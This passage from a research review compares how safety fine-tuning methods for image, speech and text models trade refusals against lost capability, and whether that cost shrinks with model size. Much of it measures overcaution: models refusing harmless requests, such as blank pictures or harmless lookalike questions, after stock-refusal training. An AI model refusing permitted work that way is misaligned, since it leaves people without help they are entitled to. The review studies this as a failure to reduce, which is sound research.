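DPO with image pairs lost far less capability than sequential SFT, but it left the model much less safe and started from a different model. Lee and colleagues later repeated both methods on the same model, Vicuna. Sequential SFT lost 21.2 points and brought the image attack success rate to 1.1%, while DPO lost 3.9 points and brought the rate to 21.3%. The training data still differed in content and size, and the safety levels are too far apart to rank the methods.

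Mixed SFT is the more informative comparison because it used the same safety examples and loss as sequential SFT, but trained on ordinary questions about pictures alongside the refusals rather than before them. It lost no capability and still cut the image ASR to 3.1%, so the SFT loss cannot be the whole cause of the collapse.

Mixing left the attack success rate at 44.8% on text and 39.5% on SIUO, a test that pairs a harmless sentence with a harmless picture so that together they imply danger. In one example, the user wants to nap in a beautiful spot, and the picture shows railway tracks. Sequential SFT lowered the SIUO rate to 7.2%.

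Averaging weights worked better here than in Sun and colleagues' text experiments, where it preserved ability mainly by giving up safety. Lee and colleagues combined 40% of the sequential model's weights with 60% of those from a version trained further on conversations about pictures. The combined model was as safe as the sequential model, with ASRs of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and its average capability score of 61.6 was about 20 points higher. On Vicuna, the same method recovered only about 10 of the 21 points lost, but it cut XSTest refusals from 92.8% to 31.1% with almost no change in ASR. Most of the sequential model's refusals of harmless prompts evidently added nothing to its safety.

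### Stock refusals and harmless pictures

In text models, repeating one stock refusal did more damage than varied replies. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found the same with pictures. They compared three sets of about 3,000 examples, each with 2,000 unsafe ones:

- The text set contains harmful written requests with safe replies from a Llama model. Each example came with a plain black picture.
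- The stock set is VLGuard with its original replies, most of which begin "I'm sorry".
- The explained set has the same requests and pictures as VLGuard, but for the unsafe ones a larger model wrote replies that analyse the danger before responding safely.

The next table shows the average score on three capability tests (MMStar, MMMU and the multi-image part of MMT-Bench) and the attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep, a test with harmful requests written inside images. Because MiMo-VL is a reasoning model, Ding and colleagues added a chain of reasoning to the replies used to train it.

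| | LLaVA-1.5-13B: ability | ASR | Qwen2-VL-7B: ability | ASR | InternVL2.5-8B: ability | ASR | MiMo-VL-7B: ability | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 38.8 | 64.1 | 11.0 |
| Text set | 38.2 | 3.6 | 56.5 | 18.8 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 62.3 | 8.6 |
| Stock set | 36.3 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 5.4 |
| Explained set | 38.5 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 0.2 | 58.2 | 0.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |

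Training on the text set lowered capability by 1 to 2 points, and Ding and colleagues put the typical loss at 1%. It also gave the least protection, with InternVL still giving harmful answers to 30.6% of the FigStep requests, so the capability loss was small partly because the training had little effect.

Models trained on the stock set lost between 1.6 and 19.7 points. The largest single drop in the main experiments was Qwen's 17.1 points on MMT-Bench, where each question comes with several pictures. Replacing the stock replies with explained ones barely changed the attack success rate on FigStep, but it reduced the average loss from 11.2 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 19.7 to 3.3 for MiMo-VL. The difference must come from the replies, since the requests and pictures were identical.

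Text-only training does not reliably preserve capability either. On another model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, it lowered the MMMU score from 46.0% to 4.3%, while scores on four other tests fell by 1 to 4 points. An MMMU score so far below chance again suggests that the marking program could not read some replies. The learning rate, four times the one used for the explained set, may have contributed to the drop.

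To find out what set off the refusals, Ding and colleagues took harmless instructions from MSSBench, a test in which the picture determines whether a request is safe. They gave them to models trained on the stock set in three forms:

| | Qwen2-VL-7B refuses | InternVL2.5-8B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 17.6% | 38.0% |
| With the matching harmless picture | 32.6% | 42.5% |
| With a blank white picture | 42.2% | 48.7% |

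Before the training, Qwen and InternVL both responded appropriately to more than 99% of the harmless situations. After it, adding a blank picture more than doubled Qwen's refusals. InternVL refused more often with or without a picture, so the image accounts for a smaller part of its problem.

Pairing refusals with pictures is apparently not enough to cause this. The text set also paired its refusals with all-black pictures, and after training on it, Qwen and InternVL still handled more than 99% of the harmless MSSBench situations correctly. The danger in that set is clear from the written request, while in VLGuard it is often in the picture, and training a model only to say sorry does little to teach it which pictures are dangerous. That explanation fits the results, although the two sets also differ in who wrote the replies.

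Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their own dataset, MIS. Each of its 4,000 training examples has two pictures and a reply that describes them, reasons about the risk and then responds safely. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to begin with "I'm sorry" and trained InternVL on both versions, with 500 ordinary examples added.

| | Original model | Reasoned replies | Replies beginning "I'm sorry" |
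|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on two-picture requests, easier set | 80.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Harmless MSSBench situations handled correctly | 99.7% | 87.7% | 43.7% |
| Average of five capability tests | 60.5% | 61.3% | 59.9% |

The stock opening lowered measured ability by 1.4 points and accuracy on harmless requests by 44 points, while safety on these requests stayed almost the same. GPT-4o may have changed more than the opening, however. The 87.7% is somewhat too low because the grader marked down some helpful replies that also contained a warning. One such reply gave sensible advice about a child's tennis grip and mentioned protective gear.

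The capability tests barely reflect over-refusal. After training on VLGuard, InternVL's scores fell by only 1.6 points on average. But on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with pictures that look sensitive, its refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 87.3%. Training on the text set and on the reasoned replies also raised the rate, to 26.7% and 20.3% respectively.

### Reinforcement learning on requests with pictures

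A reward can penalize unnecessary refusals directly. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, built such a reward for two Qwen3-VL reasoning models, using 3,000 requests with pictures. The model has to describe the picture and then label the picture, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, before it answers or refuses. The reward is

R = F · (0.5 · T + 0.5 · B)

F is 1 if the reply follows the required format and 0 otherwise. T is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, T is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. B is 1 only if the combination label is right and the model acts correctly, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

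If the model correctly judges the text and the combination of text and picture, misjudges the picture alone, and acts correctly, T is 0.75 and B is 1, so the reward is 0.875. A model that labels everything unsafe and always refuses gets no reward on harmless requests, even if its refusals are polite.

Rong and colleagues compared this with SFT on VLGuard and with Think-in-Safety, an SFT dataset whose replies include reasoning about risk. They also tested ECSO, which needs no training and replaces the picture with a written description to make an unsafe reply less likely. Safety in the next table is the average score on three jailbreak tests, which a judge model graded from 0 to 100. Ability is the average score on five tests of visual knowledge, mathematics and perception.

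| | 4B: safety | MOSSBench refusals, % | Ability | 8B: safety | MOSSBench refusals, % | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6 | 27.0 | 76.3 | 89.3 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT on VLGuard | 96.9 | 98.3 | 16.5 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 17.0 |
| SFT on Think-in-Safety | 97.9 | 68.7 | 58.7 | 97.7 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| ECSO | 94.5 | 29.0 | 76.4 | 95.7 | 26.3 | 78.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 24.3 | 78.1 | 99.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

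SafeGRPO has the best result in every column, so it leads however one weighs safety against ability. The size of its lead is harder to interpret, because after SFT on VLGuard both models scored below 20% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, where guessing would give about 50%. Rong and colleagues say that the trained models tended to abandon the answer format the tests require and also overfitted to the safety data.

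Ding and colleagues warned that safety data without reasoning could break a reasoning model, so they added reasoning to VLGuard before training MiMo-VL on it. MiMo-VL lost about 20 points on average, a third of what the Qwen3-VL models lost.

SFT on Think-in-Safety is a fairer comparison because its replies do contain reasoning, and it still lost 17.5 and 26.0 points. But the SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, different data, and no KL anchor. The reinforcement learning runs trained the model on replies it had just written, which probably helped preserve the answer format. They also rewarded it for answering harmless requests, which no SFT run did, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

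ECSO closed more than a third of the distance to a perfect safety score without measurable loss of ability, but it didn't work on harder cases. When Ding and colleagues used it on requests made dangerous by the combination of two pictures, InternVL's attack success rate rose from 80.1% to 81.5%.

### Preference pairs that differ only in the picture

DPO compares two replies to the same request. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, added a second comparison, between two pictures for the same reply. A question about planning an event, for example, becomes dangerous when it comes with a photograph of a riot. Their dataset has 53,101 requests, including 10,115 pairs in which the text is identical and an edited picture changes whether the request is safe. The extra loss is

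L = −ln σ( β [ r(y, m) − r(y, m′) ] )

Here y is the preferred reply to the request with picture m, and m′ is the other picture. As in DPO, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

Refusing regardless of the picture does not lower this loss. If training makes the same refusal ten times more likely with both pictures, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at its starting value of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. It falls only when the model becomes more likely to refuse with the dangerous picture than with the harmless one, or more likely to help with the harmless one.

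Wu and colleagues first ran SFT on 20,000 of their examples, then continued with preference training on their own data or on one of four older datasets. Every preference run also included a small SFT term. The table leaves out RLHF-V, which hardly changed safety. Safety is the share of harmless replies across eight tests, averaged over three training runs. Ability is the average score on three visual tests.

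| | Qwen2-VL-7B: safety | Ability | InternVL3.5-8B: safety | Ability | Qwen3-VL-8B: safety | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 46.9 | 80.8 | 56.8 | 92.0 | 66.3 |
| SFT | 87.1 | 46.7 | 89.0 | 55.5 | 90.5 | 64.6 |
| SFT, then MM-RLHF | 95.5 | 46.4 | 93.9 | 56.0 | 93.0 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then SPA-VL | 93.8 | 45.7 | 94.6 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 | 46.4 | 96.1 | 55.3 | 94.8 | 63.3 |
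| SFT, then ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 46.0 | 96.9 | 57.6 | 96.4 | 65.7 |

SFT lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points here, far less than in the collapses with VLGuard. It trained on the best of nine candidate replies from different models, scored for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and almost half the requests in the dataset were harmless. However, SFT also made Qwen3-VL slightly less safe, presumably because the original model was already safer than some of the replies it learned to imitate.

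On InternVL and Qwen3-VL, training on ContraSafe-VL gave better safety and ability than training on any of the older datasets compared. Qwen3-VL's ability score fell 0.6 points below the original model's after training on ContraSafe-VL, and 3 to 4 points below it after training on the three older datasets. Most of the extra loss came from MathVision, a test of mathematics with diagrams. The optimization settings were the same throughout, so the choice of preference data can change the loss by more than 3 points. However, ContraSafe-VL had an advantage because the SFT stage had already used the same kind of data.

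Wu and colleagues report over-refusal mostly in plots, which show that models trained with their method refuse fewer harmless requests than models trained with the alternatives. They give exact figures for Qwen2-VL, averaged over MOSSBench and a second set. With 1,000 preference examples, the model refused 4.1% of harmless requests and scored 87.9% on safety. With 20,000 examples, the figures were 8.9% and 95.9%, and with the full dataset they were 6.3% and 96.9%. Moving from 20,000 examples to the full dataset thus made the model slightly safer while reducing its refusals, so greater safety doesn't always come with more over-refusal. In an ablation, removing the pairs of pictures and their loss worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal, as did replacing the contrasting picture with a random crop of the original.

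### Speech

Speech models have a similar design, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder, and their refusals also weaken when developers add audio input. There is little evidence on how much capability these models lose when developers restore the refusals. None of the studies below compares SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning on the same speech model.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, come closest to comparing methods directly, testing four kinds of SFT and one representation method on three Qwen models. They converted written questions to speech. For some runs, they had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about befriending cats. Using these rewrites instead of unrelated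 harmless questions reduced over-refusal by an average of 6.2 points at similar safety. Closely matched harmless examples had a similar effect when text models were trained to resist jailbreaks.

Their representation method works in three steps:

1. Run harmful questions with an added instruction to refuse, run the harmless partners normally, and average the difference between the final activations.
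2. Keep only the components that most raise the score of the token "I", with which these models usually begin a refusal.
3. Train LoRA adapters to add the resulting vector to the original activations for harmful questions and to subtract it for harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues report that this method matched or exceeded the safety of the best SFT method, with a refusal rate on harmless questions that was 5.8 points lower. Compared with the original models, over-refusal rose by 0.9 points on average. Scores for spoken conversation stayed about the same on the two newer models. The SFT runs had the same penalty on weight changes, so that penalty doesn't explain the gap, but subtracting the vector might. Circuit breakers only try to keep activations for harmless text where they were, whereas this method pushes them away from refusal.

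Steering may transfer less easily. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two steering vectors built from questions in computer-generated speech, and both raised the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. The first was the average activation for harmless speech minus the average for harmful speech. This is close to the reverse of a refusal direction, so one would expect it to increase harmful answers. The second was the average for harmful questions that the model refused minus the average for those it answered, which should have increased refusals. *SARSteer* instead takes the vector from written refusals and removes the part that overlaps with the main directions of harmless speech.

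Lin and colleagues also tested two safety prompts on Qwen2-Audio, which change no weights:

| | Harmful questions refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Score on AIR-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 62.0% | 21.6% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 7.39 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 7.31 |

The general score fell by at most 0.12 while refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones nearly tripled. As in the image tests, the general score barely reflected the increase in these refusals. With AdaShield, refusals of harmless questions rose slightly more than refusals of harmful ones.

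*AOR-Bench* (2026) presents what it describes as the first test designed for over-refusal in audio models. Earlier work relied on text tests converted to speech. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats the alignment tax as a critical problem for these models, but equates it with over-refusal and so doesn't count lost knowledge or listening ability.

### Whether the text ranking carries over

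The finding about stock refusals carries over best. The evidence for it on images comes from four models trained on the same requests with different replies, and from the separate experiment with "I'm sorry". Rewriting refusals had a similar effect on text reasoning models. The image results also show that a model can come to treat a picture itself as a reason to refuse, which text-only tests will miss.

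Reinforcement learning beat SFT on images as it did on text, but the gap of 19 to 27 points between SafeGRPO and Think-in-Safety probably overstates its usual advantage. On text, it beat SFT with good replies by less than 4 points. On image models, the SFT stage in the ContraSafe-VL experiments lost less than 2 points, so a method that lost nothing would have beaten it by less than 2 points.

There is less reason to prefer DPO to SFT. The 2024 comparison seems to favour DPO, but in the same study mixed SFT lost less capability than DPO with image pairs. Mixed SFT was also safer on images, though not on text. In the later experiments, preference training came after SFT instead of replacing it, and how much capability it removed varied with the dataset.

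Representation methods may rank as high as reinforcement learning for image models. One image model trained with circuit breakers scored within half a point of its original capability score. However, that experiment didn't measure how often the model refused harmless pictures, which was the problem that capability scores most often missed in the other studies.

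## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. If larger models lose less capability in safety training, commercial models lose less than these experiments measured, and the choice of method may matter less for them. Two early papers from Anthropic reported this trend, but neither tested refusal training on its own.

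### Anthropic's results from 2021 and 2022

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To make the models behave like assistants, they put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, at the start of the prompt. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to predict text as if those conversations were still in the prompt.

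With the prompt, the smaller models solved fewer problems on two programming tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distillation lowered the score slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, and Askell and colleagues warn that stronger interventions could still reduce capability.

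In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a stronger intervention on models of the same sizes. They rewarded replies that people would find helpful, and replies that people would find harmless when someone tried to provoke a harmful one. They compared each model with its pretrained version on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the training lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, these two largest models scored about the same before and after training.

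That difference suggests that assistant training taught the large models to treat a question as something to answer, which raw pretrained models often don't do without worked examples. This gain could hide a loss caused by refusals, and these averages can't separate the two because the models learned helpfulness and harmlessness together. The training data also suited the largest models best, since the replies people rated came mainly from 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues note that this may have contributed to the trend.

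One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They trained preference models, which score replies instead of writing them, and increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold. Accuracy at identifying the more helpful reply fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Larger models were evidently better at learning both goals at once, at least when scoring replies.

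### Effort needed to reach a fixed target

The Anthropic papers compare models after similar training, not at the same level of safety. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale starts from a fixed safety target and defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model of size N to that target. The proposed law is

B(N) = a · N^α

If the budget for safety training grows in proportion to N, safety takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Canale calls the second case alignment debt. The resource can be the number of failures to fix, the training effort or the capability lost. Capability lost at equal safety is the safety tax, but both of Canale's studies measured effort and used capability only as a limit. In the study of language models, for example, a run did not count as reaching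 the target if its MMLU score had fallen by more than 2 points.

Canale registered the analysis and the rule for interpreting it before seeing the results. The result counts as "scaling helps" if the whole margin of error for α is below 0.9, and as "alignment debt" if the whole margin is above 1.1. If the margin falls entirely between those values, safety keeps pace with size. Any other result is undetermined.

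The first study reanalysed public data on Pythia classifiers, which label text, for example as spam or not spam. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them to resist adversarial text. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate (ASR) to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A classifier ten times larger therefore needed about four times the compute. An "attack" here makes a classifier choose the wrong label, which is very different from making an assistant help with a crime.

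For the second study, Canale used low-rank adapters to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, then repeated two of the analyses on Qwen3. The margins of error used for the verdicts are in brackets.

| Behaviour corrected | Target | α, Qwen2.5 0.5B–72B | Verdict | α, Qwen3 0.6B–14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | 10% or less | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Scaling helps | −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) |
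| Risky stated attitudes, such as seeking power | 5% or less | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Scaling helps | 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) |
| Agreeing with the user's views | 55% or less | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined | Not run |

With α = 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute but only 30% as many examples, because each example takes ten times as much compute.

Canale reports weaknesses in the favourable verdicts. Counting only models with at least 7 billion parameters raises the exponents to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky attitudes, so much of the advantage comes from the smallest models. Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57. On Qwen3, the verdict for risky attitudes depends on the smallest model.

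These behaviours don't include refusing harmful requests. Canale explored jailbreaks during development but dropped them before registering the study. The limit on MMLU does provide some evidence about capability. Of the Qwen2.5 models, only the smallest lost a measurable amount while Canale corrected it, and the smallest Qwen3 model did too. This fits Anthropic's finding that small models lose the most, but it provides little evidence about differences among larger ones.

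### One refusal dataset at five sizes

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) report the longest series of results for refusal training itself in *STAR-1*. They fine-tuned all the weights of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples, with the same default settings. The safety score is the average percentage of safe replies on four tests, and the reasoning score is the average percentage score on five tests.

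| Model | Safety before | After | Reasoning before | After | Change on MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen, 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama, 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen, 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.2 |

All five models ended up within six points of each other on safety, so this roughly compares their reasoning changes at the same safety level. The four smaller models lost between 1.1 and 3.0 points of reasoning, with no consistent trend by size, and the 32B model gained 1.3. That gain came from solving 12 more HumanEval problems and 10 more GPQA questions, partly offset by two fewer on AIME. The reasoning average gives AIME's 30 questions the same total weight as MMLU-Pro's 12,102, so one AIME question moves it by 0.7 points.

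MMLU-Pro is the only one of the five tests large enough to reliably show changes of about a point, and only the 1.5B model lost accuracy on it. But the larger models started out safer. The 32B model's safety score had to rise by only 28 points, compared with 55 for the 1.5B model, so its training may have changed it less.

Other experiments show no such benefit from size. In the SAVeR² experiments, SFT on STAR-1 lowered average ability by 2.4 points at 1.5B, 4.0 at 7B and 4.6 at 14B. Using LoRA, Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw a slight drop on two coding tests at 14B but some improvement at 7B. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports very similar results for 7B and 13B models, but that range is too narrow to reveal much of a trend.

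The choice of starting model and test settings can matter far more than size. Training on STAR-1 lowered reasoning scores by 3.0 points in the 7B model Wang and colleagues used, but by 17.1 points in the one Xie and colleagues used. Large models can also lose a lot of capability when the training data are bad enough, as happened when Huang and colleagues trained a 32B model on DirectRefusal.

### The gap between methods

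Even if the average loss fell with size, one method could still cost much more than another. Four studies include the same pair of methods or datasets at two or more sizes. The table gives the difference between their capability scores, in points:

| Comparison | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, rewritten against original (Xie and colleagues) | 30.2 at 7B | 13.1 at 32B |
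| DPO against flow steering, MMLU only (Guan and colleagues) | 15.0 at 1.5B | −0.8 at 14B |
| PPO against SFT on STAR-1 (SAVeR² experiments) | 0.6 at 1.5B and 7B | 3.5 at 14B |
| SFT on STAR-1 against SFT on all of SafeChain (Wang and colleagues) | 3.0 at 1.5B | −2.3 at 7B |

A negative number means the order reversed. The gap narrowed in the two cases where one option had badly damaged the small model. Larger models may be harder to damage, although Xie and colleagues also changed one of the four tests between sizes. The gap grew when neither method did severe damage, as in the SAVeR² experiments. Outside safety training, SFT on a larger model's replies also caused more forgetting in an 8B Llama model than in a 1B one, while reinforcement learning caused little in either.

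The reversal between STAR-1 and SafeChain matters less than it appears to because it comes mostly from AIME, where STAR-1 was three questions ahead at 1.5B and three behind at 7B. Without AIME, STAR-1 leads by 1.3 points at 1.5B and trails by 0.4 at 7B. The SafeChain models were also much less safe, scoring about 71% on safety compared with more than 90% for the STAR-1 models.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) compares SafeChain with circuit breakers, both using LoRA, on four reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 20%, even with extra reasoning examples in the training mix. Circuit breakers lowered it less, but still by nearly 10% on one 7B model and on the 14B model, so the largest model was among those they hurt most. The same method had caused almost no loss of capability in the ordinary Llama-3-8B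 assistant.

Model size may more clearly affect how much safety depends on the form of the training data. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning chains from STAR-1, the safety score was 36.2 points lower at 1.5B, 14.1 at 7B and 5.1 at 8B. They attribute the narrowing gap to size. But the 7B and 8B models are almost the same size and belong to different families, so the drop from 14.1 to 5.1 must have another cause.

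### Reports from developers

In one of two published experiments on mixing safety and ordinary data in its own models, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in the reinforcement learning stage of *Llama 2* (2023) and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. Meta reports no notable loss of helpfulness, but it scored the replies with its own helpfulness reward model, which may not detect a decline in mathematics or coding. The reward model may also not detect over-refusal on prompts unlike those in Meta's test set, and the released 70B chat model refused many harmless XSTest prompts.

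*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. The 70B model was also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so it could reach a given level of safety with fewer false refusals. Meta therefore used different safety data mixes for different model sizes.

A small model that needs more safety data has less room for everything else, which could raise its safety tax. But Meta's size comparison covers only policy violations and false refusals, so it doesn't show whether the 8B model lost more knowledge or reasoning. In experiments on two 7B models, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that usefulness declined gradually as the share of safety data rose. At very high shares, usefulness fell noticeably and the models got no safer.

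The Llama 3 report also states that a defence against long jailbreak prompts had "little to no impact" on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness, but gives no figures. This is weaker evidence than a published measurement because readers can't tell how large a loss the tests could have detected, or which helpfulness measures were exceptions.

Outsiders can compare a developer's pretrained and finished models, but the difference includes the effects of all post-training, so they can't tell how much of any loss came from safety training. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) made this comparison for six model families on two-choice questions in 101 languages. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, lost 9.5 points, while Qwen 3.5, with 35 billion, lost 1.0 and Llama 3, with 8 billion, lost 1.7. Total size therefore doesn't determine the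 loss, although Qwen 3.5 uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

### From small experiments to frontier models

Most of the experiments give a finished assistant separate safety training, with little or nothing in the data that rewards it for staying good at mathematics. Developers of large models, however, usually train on everything together. Meta combined helpfulness and safety data in the same SFT stage for Llama 3, and *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) treats a mix with 15% safety data as closer to real practice than safety data alone. OpenAI greatly reduced InstructGPT's capability losses by mixing in further training on pretraining text. Mixing also worked better in the image experiments, where including refusals in ordinary training caused no capability loss but adding them afterwards caused a collapse.

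Small experiments therefore probably overstate the capability loss for a large developer. However, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that mixing general preference pairs into safety preference training made models less safe at every size and proportion tested. A developer who adds more safety data to compensate loses some of the protection that mixing gives against capability loss.

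Mixed training also makes the tax harder to measure, because there is no model from just before the safety training. The developer would have to repeat all of post-training without the safety data and compare the two models, ideally with the same amount of ordinary data in both runs. Meta's Llama 2 experiment did this for one stage. The second run would be very expensive for a frontier model.

Extrapolating from small models is risky even when the trend among them is smooth. Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the burden of large ones. Suppose addressing one risk takes 9 · N^0.5 units of effort and addressing another takes N^1.2. At N = 1, the total has a local exponent of 0.57, so it grows more slowly than N. At N = 1,000, the second risk dominates and the exponent is 1.15. The same reasoning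 would apply to lost capability if the losses from different risks added up, but no experiment has tested whether they do.

The safety target may also rise with model size. A model that knows more biology can give more dangerous help, so its developer may want it to refuse more kinds of request and withstand more determined attackers. Canale's exponents describe the effort needed to meet the same target at every size. If a developer tightens the target for each new model, the effort could grow even where those exponents are well below 1.
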